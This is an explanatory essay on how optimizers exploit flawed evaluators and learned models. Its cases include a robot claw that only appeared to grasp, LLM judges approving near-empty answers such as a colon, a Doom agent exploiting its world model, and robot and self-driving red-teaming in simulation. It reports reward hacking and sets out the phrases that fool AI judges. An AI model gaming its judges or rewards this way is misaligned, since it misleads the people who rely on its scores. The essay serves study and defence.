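People who judge by eye don't publish a test procedure, and they may not know what would fool them. The robot claw that only seemed to hold an object fooled judges of this kind. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how people judged the agent controlling the claw. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The system works out a reward function that would explain the person's choices, and the agent trains on it. As the agent improves, the system shows the person the clips it is least certain about.

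This method needs little of the person's time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour, while it practised for about 70 simulated hours. The agent is therefore rewarded mostly by a model of the judge, and the person sees only a sample of what it does. If the person misjudges a few clips, the model can learn the mistake and reward the wrong behaviour many times.

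Someone with general knowledge could have thought of the claw's trick, since a picture from one camera doesn't show how far away things are. Dharna and colleagues treat the case as a test of whether human judgement can replace a faulty score. Anyone proposing that replacement could have asked what the judges would be able to see.

Predicting how well the trick would work would have been harder, because that depended on the camera angle, the size of the claw, any shadows, and how carefully people looked at short clips. But a designer who had thought of the trick could have checked by moving the simulated claw into position and looking at the screen. The agent began with random movements and kept whatever earned approval, without reasoning about human vision. The case shows that a person could have predicted this loophole, but gives no evidence that an AI system did.

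### Judges that accept a colon

Developers now often use a language model as the judge, because it works faster than people and can grade answers that a simple program can't. In one common arrangement, the judge receives a question, a correct reference answer and another model's response. The response earns a reward of 1 if the judge labels it a match for the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. This seems safer than asking for a general opinion, because the judge is given the correct answer.

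Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a loophole in an AI judge by accident. They were training a model, with Qwen2.5-72B judging its responses, when the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept approving.

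The researchers then used five sets of questions to test a range of judges with ten nearly empty responses, including a blank space, a full stop, a colon and the word for "solution" in several languages. The table gives the average percentage of these responses that six of the judges approved for school arithmetic (the GSM8K set), competition mathematics (AIME) and all five sets together.

| Judge | School arithmetic | Competition mathematics | All five sets |
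|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 | 54.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 3.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1 | 82.0 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 |
| o1 | 17.6 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude 4 | 4.7 | 28.2 | 12.4 |

A cautious designer could have guessed that a trained judge might reward the look of an answer over its content, as teachers sometimes do with a confident essay. Few people would have guessed that a colon alone could win its approval, and probably no one could have worked out the numbers in the table without testing. Claude 4 never approved a blank space on one set of general questions, but approved it 58 percent of the time on a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4o was easier to fool on easy mathematics than on hard, while Claude 4 was easier to fool on hard mathematics.

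Model size didn't reliably predict how often a judge would accept empty answers either. Among seven Qwen models, the smallest accepted the fewest, but it was nearly useless as a judge because its verdicts hardly agreed with people's. The acceptance rate rose in the next two sizes, fell in the middle of the range and rose again in the two largest, which were among the worst.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts cut Qwen2.5-72B's false approvals on the general questions from 51 to 5 percent, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's on school arithmetic from 13 to 88 percent. Giving the judge only the response and the reference answer, without the question, worked much better in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's false approvals on school arithmetic fell from 88 percent to zero, although on one set of open-ended questions they fell only from 62 to 50 percent.

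A later survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), describes a tendency for judges to solve the question themselves instead of assessing the response, which is stronger in larger models. A judge that has solved the problem may approve its own solution because it matches the reference. This could explain why hiding the question helps and why GPT-4o made more mistakes on easy problems. It doesn't explain why Llama-3-8B approved 82 percent of empty answers to competition problems that it could probably rarely solve.

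Once the researchers knew that some phrases worked, they could predict others by looking for wording that a language program rated as similar. GPT-4o approved one such phrase, "mental process", on 16 percent of the arithmetic questions. They still had to test each new phrase to learn its success rate.

The remedy also worked on phrases that the judge had not been trained to reject. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. None of these sentences matched the ten empty responses used for testing. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined set approved the empty responses only 0.1 percent of the time on average and still agreed closely with human markers. The researchers suspect that phrases from the end of a solution, such as those announcing a final check, could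 also fool judges, but they did not test this.

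## How errors in a model spoil the plans made with it

Some loopholes take only one step to test. To find out whether an AI judge will approve a phrase that announces a final check, someone submits the phrase and sees the verdict, so a wrong prediction wastes a single query. Many other loopholes, such as the lagoon circuit in CoastRunners and the tax scheme with the straddle, work only if several steps succeed in the right order. A model can predict nearly every step of such a plan correctly and still be wrong about the outcome.

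### Small errors over many steps

Suppose each step of a plan has a 1 percent chance of turning out differently from what the model predicts. If the steps are independent, a plan of *n* steps goes entirely as predicted with probability 0.99ⁿ. That probability is about 95 percent for 5 steps, falls just below 50 percent at 69 steps, and is about 37 percent for 100 steps.

This arithmetic treats every departure as the end of the plan. Reinforcement learning has a more careful version, the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). It takes one policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and limits how far the total reward predicted by a model can be from the total in the world. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

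|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

Here *V* is the expected total reward in the world, and *V̂* is the expected total reward in the model. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward at any step. ε_T is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, found by adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. A 1 percent chance that the world departs from the model's prediction therefore gives ε_T = 0.02, because the sum counts that 1 percent once where the model put it and once where it belongs.

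With γ = 0.99, a policy can earn at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the model gets the rewards exactly right and has a 1 percent chance of departure per step, the lemma limits the prediction's error only to 99, so it guarantees almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr show that this is too gloomy. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh 1 percent of the whole probability at every step, including the part that has already gone astray. They instead track how much the predicted and actual probabilities still overlap, which after *t* steps is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, or 0.99ᵗ in this example. That gives the bound

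|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

and the possible error falls from 99 to just under 50. They also give a version without discounting, for plans of fixed length. It limits the error to about 37 points out of 100 for a 100-step plan, and to a tenth of a point out of 5 for a 5-step plan.

These are worst-case bounds, and most plans will do better. Lobel and Parr's example of the worst case has only two states, one that gives 1 point per step and one that gives none. In one description, the agent stays in the first state forever, and in the other, it has a 1 percent chance of leaving at each step and can never return. Some loopholes are a bit like this, since a taxpayer probably can't reuse a scheme that an auditor has spotted. But a boat that misses a target in the lagoon loses a few points and can try again.

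The bounds also assume that the model could be equally wrong everywhere. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a form of the lemma that averages the error over the situations the policy meets in the real system. A model of CoastRunners could predict the far side of the course very badly and still predict the lagoon circuit well.

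Jiang then asks why learned models have such a bad reputation for accumulating errors, when in theory they should do about as well as other methods. Jiang's explanation is that developers often measure single-step error in the wrong way, training the model to produce a next frame that is numerically close to the real one. A numerically close frame can still show an arrangement that the real system could never produce, and the model then has to predict what follows from it.

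Jiang says a numerically close prediction is good enough if the value of a situation changes smoothly, because nearly the right position is then worth nearly the right number of points. Linear control problems have this property. Loopholes often don't, because many depend on a threshold. A patch either passes the tests or fails them, and a screen in Pokémon Red either counted as new or didn't. Near a threshold, a very small error in the model can mean that a plan predicted to earn full marks earns none.

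### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The lemma concerns a policy that somebody has already chosen. A person looking for loopholes compares many candidates and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, and this selection introduces another error.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 candidate exploits that all have a true value of zero, and its errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The model is unbiased, since it overrates candidates as often as it underrates them. But the highest score will be about 3.2 on average, because choosing the highest score means choosing the largest overestimate. Searching a million such candidates would raise that average to about 4.9, though the winner would still be worthless.

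Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They show that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The size of the disappointment depends on how different the options really are. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for a choice among three. If all three are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If their true values are 1 apart, the shortfall is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73 percent of the time. At 3 apart, these become 0.07 and 98 percent. (The original paper had put the middle figure at 0.22. Its simulation contained an error, which a consultant pointed out.)

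The curse does little harm when one candidate is far better than the rest. If a loophole would multiply the score by ten, ordinary noise in the model is unlikely to hide it or to make another candidate appear to score as high.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate using prior knowledge. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 works and is worth 3 points, and the others are worth nothing. With the same noise as before, a predicted score of 3.2 is about 164 times as likely to come from a working candidate as from a worthless one. But worthless candidates outnumber working ones 999 to 1, so the chance that this candidate works is only about 14 percent. That may well justify a trial if trials are easy, but it would be a poor basis for a plan that allows only one attempt.

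This calculation treats the errors as independent, but a real model tends to make the same mistake about similar behaviours. If it overrates every candidate by the same amount, the ranking is unaffected. If it overrates one strange kind of behaviour, a thorough search will keep returning examples of that kind. People using a model to find loopholes look for strange behaviour with a surprisingly high score, which can come from either a gap in the specification or a mistake in the model. Someone who trusted the simulator's model of water would have thought the simulated creatures that swam by twitching were a real discovery.

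### An agent that stopped the monsters firing

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a search that found such mistakes. The agent had to survive in a scenario from the shooting game Doom, in which monsters across the room throw fireballs. It scored one point for each time step it stayed alive, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counted as solved at an average score above 750.

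The researchers first recorded 10,000 episodes of an agent moving at random. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to use the current situation and the agent's action to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent was about to die. Together these made a playable imitation of the game. The researchers then trained a small controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers entirely inside the imitation, using an evolutionary search for the settings that kept the agent alive longest. They put the controller into the real game only after this training.

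In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the imaginary monsters from firing in some episodes. In others, a fireball began to form and the agent moved to put it out. Neither trick exists in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the internal state of the network generating the game, much like a player who can see the game engine's memory. They also explain that the search tends to lead to situations unlike those in the recordings, where the model had no examples to learn from.

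To remedy this, the researchers added noise to the imitation. The second network produces a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the imitation samples from that range. At a higher temperature, the fireballs move less predictably and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. The researchers trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 plays of the real game.

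| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

In the real game, the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did slightly worse than an agent that moved at random, which scored 210. The controller that did best in the real game came from a model in which it had scored less than half as much as those two.

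The top row is a weaker example of clever exploitation than it appears. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, because the model always settled on the most likely next frame and a monster usually isn't firing. Every controller would have survived, so the search had nothing to exploit or learn. The movements that stopped the monsters from firing are better evidence for the optimizer's curse, because in that case the result depended on what the agent did.

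The imitation also had errors that did no harm. It often got the number of monsters wrong, but the agent trained in it still beat the best score on the public leaderboard, which was 820. Nobody could have told from the model alone which errors were harmless, or that 1.15 was the right temperature. The researchers learned that by playing the real game, which in this case needed only software runs.

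### Learned simulators since then

Training inside a learned model has since become common, particularly for robots, because each real attempt takes time and may break something. The models are now far better than the one for Doom, but the same problem persists. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, calls model exploitation the characteristic failure of rehearsing behaviour in a model. *RENEW* (2026), which uses preference judgements to repair errors in the model, defines model exploitation as a policy finding transitions that the model gets wrong and using them to earn returns that don't carry over to the real environment.

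*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable when it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better in the real world. Its mathematical analysis finds that this is essentially unavoidable for any imperfect model if the set of policies is large enough. For a weaker definition of exploitation, it also derives a "safe horizon", the plan length within which a planner can still rely on the model. This is consistent with the arithmetic for 5 and 100 steps.

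Greater accuracy on average does not cure the problem. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that a model can be 99 percent accurate and fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can then learn to visit again and again. They propose choosing the model *M̂* to solve

min over *M̂* of max over π of |*V*_π(*M*) − *V*_π(*M̂*)|,

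where *M* is the real environment and π a policy. In words, they look for the model whose worst mistake about any policy is as small as possible. To find the bad mistakes, they train a second agent whose reward is the model's error. It goes wherever the model is most wrong, the researchers collect real data there, and the model learns from them. In a simple illustration, an agent has to cross a room through a gap in a wall, and a strong wind blows in the gap. Random movement rarely reaches the gap, so the first model gets the wind wrong, and the second agent then heads straight for it.

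In a test by Dann and colleagues on a simulated pendulum, the method raised the model's typical error overall from 0.055 to 0.076, but lowered it from 0.178 to 0.081 in the regions where the physics changes sharply. They consider this a good trade because those are the regions a policy could exploit.

They then trained new policies entirely inside the finished models, on four standard control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Policies trained in an ordinary learned model failed on three tasks, while those trained in their own model came close to the best possible score on all four. Both kinds of model had first learned from a million steps in the "real" environment, which was itself a physics simulator. The result therefore shows how to choose informative tests, but gives little support for doing without them.

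Other groups try to keep the search away from situations the model predicts badly. *WoVR* (2026) shows a robot arm that grasps an object in the model's generated video but misses it in reality. *WoVR* starts the generated episodes from selected key frames, so that errors have fewer steps in which to build up, and keeps updating the model as the policy changes. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a network that rates how badly each stretch of generated video has gone wrong, and reduces the reward for the worst stretches.

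*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes a tradeoff in this kind of caution. A strict threshold throws away useful imagined experience, and a loose one lets in situations that the model can't predict. Caution is probably a greater drawback in a search for loopholes, because real loopholes tend to lie in behaviour that hardly anybody has tried, such as circling in a lagoon, where a model also has the least data. A planner that penalises the unfamiliar would avoid many false exploits but miss a good share of the true ones.

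Exploiting the model's errors doesn't always ruin the result. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that several policies came to rely partly on false predictions, with movements that made no sense in reality, but often worked on the real robot. It also warns that this bias can grow with further training until real performance falls.

A simulator can be useful even if it is too inaccurate to supply a finished plan. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025), Jiang distinguishes a "digital twin", accurate enough that a policy trained in it can be deployed directly, from a "vibe simulator", a rough imitation used to check that a method works before trying it on the real system. A vibe simulator can rule out hopeless approaches, but it can't show that the others will succeed. For loopholes, this would mean using a crude model to shorten the list of candidates, then confirming those that remain with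 the real evaluator.

### A ball between three discs

In all these cases a better model allows longer plans. If the chance of going off course at each step falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, a plan can be ten times as long with the same chance of staying on course. In some physical systems, a similar improvement in the model lengthens plans much less, because existing errors grow with time.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works this out for an idealised version of the game that Ruthenis and the commenter argued about. Three discs stand in a triangle near the top of a flat, frictionless table, and the ball bounces between them without losing speed. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and neighbouring discs are *L* = 5 cm apart. The player wants to keep the ball among the discs for as long as possible.

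Suppose the player's estimate of the ball's path is off to one side by a small distance *d*. Since the disc is curved, the ball strikes it at a point where the surface faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles this angle. By the time the ball has travelled the distance *L* to the next disc, the error has grown to at least 2*L*/*R* times *d*, which is five times *d*. After *N* bounces,

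*d*_N ≥ (2*L*/*R*)ᴺ × *d*₀ = 5ᴺ × *d*₀.

An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, grows by a factor of about 244 million over 12 bounces, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disc, so the player can no longer predict whether a ball aimed at the centre of the next disc will hit it. One more bounce takes the error to 12 cm, three times the width of a disc. Heninger adds that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better than atomic precision, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain.

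With a more ordinary error of a tenth of a millimetre, the forecast fails at the fourth bounce. A camera a thousand times more precise would delay the failure until the eighth. Each bounce multiplies the error by five, so each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about four bounces (5⁴ is 625 and 5⁵ is 3,125). Better reasoning would not help here, because the geometry is easy and the missing information is the exact starting position.

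This resolves part of the earlier dispute about pinball, because no realistic scan of the table would let a player plan a long sequence of flipper movements in advance and carry it out without adjusting it later. A real table is even harder to predict than an ideal one, since its bumpers push the ball and its parts are not perfectly made.

### Plans that tolerate error

Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the table where the ball's movement is chaotic. Heninger takes this as evidence that chaos limits how skilled players can be, because players who can't predict what will happen can't plan to do consistently well.

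Critics replied that the essay had shown a limit on forecasting but presented it as a limit on playing. A player who can keep the ball away from the discs doesn't need to predict how it will bounce off them, and the calculation doesn't establish how high such a player can score. The critics seem to be right on this point, because the factor of five per bounce applies to a ball that nobody touches, and a player can redirect the ball with the flippers.

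Like the lagoon circuit, the ramp shot is short, earns points, and ends where it began, so a player can repeat it without predicting far ahead. Heninger says this makes for a rather boring game, and notes that some ramps release extra balls after a few uses. Heninger guesses that the designers wanted to bring the chaos back. If so, they dealt with a dull way of scoring by making it harder to predict, and designers of other specifications could copy this defence.

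A plan can work despite a poor model if it tolerates the model's errors or corrects them. A tolerant plan works for every outcome the planner thinks possible. The hallucinating agent in NetHack couldn't know which monster would appear next, but it could keep pressing Enter until the Oracle appeared. Likewise, the robot claw could be at many points on the line between the camera and the object and still seem to be holding it. Ha and Schmidhuber's noise helped for a similar reason, because a trick that depended on one exact prediction no longer earned reward once the predictions varied.

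A correcting plan uses what happens to decide what to do next. Suppose each lap of the lagoon has a 1 percent chance of going wrong. A boat that follows a fixed list of keystrokes and never recovers from a mistake will complete an average of about 63 good laps out of 100. With an equally inaccurate model, a boat that adjusts to its current position and loses only the lap that went wrong will complete about 99.

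*Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a program that plans a short distance ahead in a learned model, takes one step, and then plans again from wherever it has ended up. On a simulated task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, the returns the model predicted were close to those the program earned, over ten episodes with each of three trained versions. The paper says the short plans and constant replanning are probably the reason, and cautions that its models of other tasks may be less accurate.

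Correction requires the planner to watch the real system while the plan is running, so every lap is also a test. Correction therefore supports only the weak claim for prediction. A tolerant plan could in principle work the first time without feedback.

Correcting the model suits loopholes whose evaluator responds quickly and lets the agent try again after a failure. Most computer games meet both conditions, as do coding tasks with unlimited test runs, but a tax return meets neither. Volkswagen met them partly, because its engineers could rehearse the official test in private but not the years of driving that exposed the hardware problems.

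Tolerance helps with loopholes where many slightly different actions all earn the score. It helps little with loopholes like Layzell's oscillators, which depended on the particular transistors on the board. It also protects only against errors the planner has thought to allow for. An engineer could have designed an oscillator to work with any transistor in the catalogue without considering how the PCs across the room would affect it.

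## Whether weaknesses found in simulation appear on real machines

Robotics and driverless cars offer useful evidence on how well simulated discoveries hold up, because researchers in both fields search a model for conditions in which a machine will fail and then try those conditions on the real machine. The search is similar to one for loopholes in a reward, except that the researchers look for an unexpectedly low score instead of an unexpectedly high one. It also tends to find the model's own mistakes, as the search in the imitation of Doom did. These fields offer less evidence on how well we can predict the reactions of evaluators such as judges or tax inspectors, because anyone can see whether a robot has picked up a cup.

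Such a forecast can produce false alarms, which are predicted failures that the real machine doesn't have, and misses, which are real failures that the model didn't predict. Researchers who test only the predicted failures can count the false alarms but can't discover the misses. In a search for loopholes, a false alarm would be an exploit that doesn't work, and a miss would be a working exploit that the search never proposed.

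### A pedestrian who hesitates

An early study with a real car, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), tested some conditions from outside the list. The researchers drove around GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, collecting laser scans, photographs and position data. They used these to build a simulated copy of the site's streets, including bumps and cracks in the road. Apollo, an open-source driving program, controlled both the simulated car and the real one.

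In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The researchers varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping and how long the stop lasted. They called a run unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on the track, with a motor pulling a dummy across the road. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe although similar cases were unsafe, and two had been comfortably safe.

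| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 14 |

The simulated failures recurred in five of the eight runs (62.5 percent), and the other three runs were false alarms. In one of the five unsafe runs, the car kept inching forward and hit the dummy, which was standing still. Eight runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if all eight were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 25 to 91 percent.

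The single miss was a near collision, in which the car passed 1.94 metres from the dummy although the simulated distance had been 5.85 metres. That simulated distance was larger than in one of the two comfortably safe cases, so it would not have revealed the risk on its own. The researchers had marked the test as risky because slightly different timings were unsafe, which turned out to be a better sign of danger.

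When a simulation rates many conditions as safe and few as dangerous, the safe list can contain more real failures than the dangerous one, even if the rate of misses is low. Here the simulation rated about 1,268 cases as safe. If one in 15 of those were unsafe on the track, there would be about 85 missed failures, compared with about 26 on the predicted list. The true number is probably much smaller, since ten of the 15 track runs used the risky timings and all five runs of the comfortably safe cases went well.

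Failures also recurred for different reasons. In the collision, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Fremont and colleagues attributed the failure in another run of the same test to planning, a type of failure in which Apollo most often switched back and forth between giving way and overtaking. In a run of the second unsafe test, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk round the car. A driverless car can get too close to someone in several ways, and any of them would confirm a prediction of danger. An exploit usually has to work in the way its planner intended, so the 62.5 percent may overstate how often simulated exploits would work on real machines.

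The simulator was more useful for choosing tests than for predicting their results. When the researchers put the timings from the track back into it, the real and simulated paths looked alike, but their largest differences were roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly. The researchers concluded that the simulator wasn't accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car. Using it to choose tests was still valuable, because eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs.

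The search varied only one pedestrian's timing, so it could not have found a danger from rain or a second pedestrian. Some simulated failures also went untested because the equipment that moved the dummy couldn't easily reproduce them.

### Shapes that make a robot fail

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed much less information about the test site. Red teaming means deliberately searching a system for weaknesses, and their method searches for small changes to an object's shape that cause the robot to fail. It requires a trained policy that controls the robot, a digital model of the object and a general physics simulator.

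The search program reshapes an object by moving some points on its surface, called handles, while holding others, called anchors, in place. The surface stretches smoothly to follow the handles. A person can choose the handles, or a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can suggest them. The program makes a batch of altered objects and has the simulated robot try each one from many starting positions. It keeps the shapes on which the robot did worst, changes a random selection of their handles, and repeats the process. On 22 household objects, the search cut a grasping policy's success by an average of 76 percent relative to the original shapes, and by 58 percent when the researchers allowed only small changes.

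They then 3D-printed four of the altered shapes and tested them on real robot arms. An arm inserting a USB plug into a socket succeeded in 90 percent of attempts with the original plug, but in only 22.5 percent with one altered plug and 55 percent with another. The simulator had predicted 25 and 45 percent for the altered plugs. With 40 attempts per plug, the differences between the predicted and real rates are small enough to be chance. In the grasping tests, success fell from 80 to 30 percent with an altered mustard bottle and from 90 to 35 percent with an altered screwdriver. All four predicted weaknesses appeared on the real robots, and for the plugs the simulator also roughly predicted how large the drop would be.

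The repair also carried over to the real arm. After more training in simulation on the altered plugs, and none on the real arm, the policy inserted the printed plugs in 90 and 82.5 percent of attempts. This is stronger evidence than the drop in success that the simulation had found the real cause. A failure could have recurred for an unrelated reason, as failures did on the test track, but training on the wrong cause would probably not have fixed it.

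This case was easier than the driverless car for several reasons. A plug is rigid, nothing else in the scene moves, and averaging over 40 attempts reduces the effect of chance. The researchers had also trained the plug policy with a framework designed to transfer assembly skills from simulation to real robots. Goel and colleagues warn that other tasks may not transfer as well, because their simulator only approximates friction and contact. The search also varied only shape, so it could not have shown whether the robot drops objects with a slippery coating. Bird and Layzell saw the same limit in simulated circuits.

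The four successes also don't show how often the simulator missed a real weakness. Apart from the original objects, the researchers printed only shapes that they expected to cause trouble. To look for misses, they would have had to print a random selection of the altered shapes that the simulator rated as harmless. If they had printed 60 and the robot had handled all 60 without trouble, they could have been fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent of the shapes rated harmless were misses. Such checks are uncommon, presumably because they require printing many more shapes.

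### Forecasts from edited photographs

A forecast can also be made without simulating movement. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied two policies that used camera images to guide a robot arm to grasp objects. Both had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations, recorded under fixed lighting on a pink table surface, and both succeeded in about 65 percent of attempts under those conditions. The researchers wanted to know how the policies would perform under conditions that were not in the demonstrations.

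The researchers started with photographs that were taken at the start of ordinary attempts and not used to train the policies. An image generator edited each photograph to follow a written instruction, such as adding a black bin beside the objects or changing the colour of the light. It made four versions of each edit, and a vision-language model chose the best one or rejected them all if none matched the instruction. The researchers collected 100 edited images for each change.

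Next, they fed each edited image to the policy and recorded its internal representation, a long list of numbers that the policy computes from what the cameras see. They compared this list, *u*, with the list *v* from each of many ordinary training images, using the distance

*d*(*u*, *v*) = 1 − (*u* · *v*)/(|*u*||*v*|),

which is zero when the two lists are proportional to each other. The average distance to the five or ten nearest training images measures how unfamiliar the edited scene is to that particular policy. If the average exceeds a threshold, the image counts as an anomaly.

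The threshold comes from the success rate that the researchers already know. A policy that succeeds in 65 percent of ordinary attempts fails in 35 percent, so they set the threshold at the point where about 35 percent of ordinary images count as anomalies. They then predict

success under a change = 1 − (share of edited images that are anomalies).

If 80 of the 100 images with blue lighting were anomalies, the forecast would be 20 percent. This assumes that failures rise in proportion to the number of unfamiliar images, which may not be true. The researchers treated the assumption as a hypothesis and tested it on the robot.

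Two policies each made at least 20 real attempts under each of twelve changes to their surroundings, for a total of more than 500. The changes were three colours of light, three colours of table surface, four extra objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. The forecast success rate differed from the measured one by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The predicted and actual rankings of the changes had correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 would mean the same order.

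Majumdar and colleagues consider the 19-point gap roughly within the noise of a 20-attempt measurement, which seems generous. If the true success rate is near one half, a rate measured over 20 attempts will be off by about 9 points on average. An error of that size could account for almost all of the 10-point gap but only about half of the 19-point gap.

Changing the table height by a few centimetres reduced a policy's success rate from about 65 to 10 percent, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. The forecast correctly ranked the height change as more harmful, which would have been hard to guess. Since the demonstrations had placed objects in many positions, someone might well have expected the policy to cope with the new table height and be confused by the person.

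This experiment could reveal misses as well as false alarms, because the researchers tested all twelve changes on the robot, including those forecast to be harmless. But they had written the list of changes themselves. The method can't detect a change that doesn't show in a photograph, such as a heavier object that looks the same. The edited lighting also didn't move the shadows as real lighting would. To search for loopholes, the method would need a different measure, because it treats unfamiliar scenes as bad for the score, and a loophole is often unfamiliar behaviour that scores very well.

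The forecasts did show where more data would help. The researchers recorded about an hour of new demonstrations under each of the three changes with the worst predicted performance, then trained one policy further on them. It succeeded two to seven times as often under those changes, and it also improved with light and table colours that were not in the new demonstrations.

### Rehearsing in generated video

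A video-generating world model can start from an edited photograph and generate the rest of a robot's attempt. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a version of Veo 2, a general video generator, that the company trained further on a large collection of robot recordings. The model receives the current view from four cameras and the robot's next intended positions, and generates the next images. The policy uses those images to choose the robot's next movements. This cycle repeats for eight seconds, and then a person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

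The researchers compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They checked the forecasts in this and later tests against more than 1,600 real attempts. The model put the eight versions in almost the right order but predicted success rates that were too low. Forecasts can correlate highly with real results and still be too low. If three policies succeed 40, 60 and 80 percent of the time and a model predicts 20, 30 and 40 percent, the correlation is perfect, but every forecast is half the real rate.

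These first tests used scenes similar to those in the training recordings. To test less familiar conditions, the researchers edited the opening image and later rebuilt the edited scene with real objects. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would reduce performance the least, a new background would reduce it more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce it the most. The videos also suggested that some failures occurred because the robot reached for a more familiar object. For example, when instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, it went for a banana.

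The researchers also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour, which is hard to test safely on hardware. In one generated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. When the researchers set up both scenes with props, the real robot did the same things. Two selected examples can't establish a false-alarm rate, but they are a good argument for testing in generated video first.

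The model simulated contact between small objects poorly, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. It also could not have found a failure that takes a minute to develop, because every rehearsal lasted only eight seconds.

Later models have predicted real success rates more closely. *PlayWorld*, whose model learned from a robot playing with objects unsupervised, reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success. *ProWorld* (2026), which also trained its model on simulated failures, reports 0.95 across three policies and four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions.

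The last figure is remarkable, but the model was given the opening image and the policy's whole sequence of actions for that session, and only had to predict their effects. If the robot chose those actions while looking at the real scene, as the matched sessions suggest, they already contain clues about the outcome. For example, a robot that has dropped something may reach for it again. Predicting a policy's performance before it has run is harder, because the model has to generate the images that the policy will respond to.

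*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, still regards hardware tests as the gold standard and finds video world models useful mainly for ranking policies. A ranking helps a developer choose between two policies, but someone looking for a specific weakness needs to know when and how each policy fails, which an overall success rate doesn't show.

### Failures that turn into successes

The Veo model was too pessimistic, which tends to cause false alarms. Several papers describe other models as too optimistic, which is worse when searching for weaknesses because it hides failures. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), the models it used for comparison generated videos of completed tasks after the robot had failed to grasp the object. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* describes this as "self-correcting" failures and calls the results false positives,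 meaning false reports of success, which count as misses in a search for failures.

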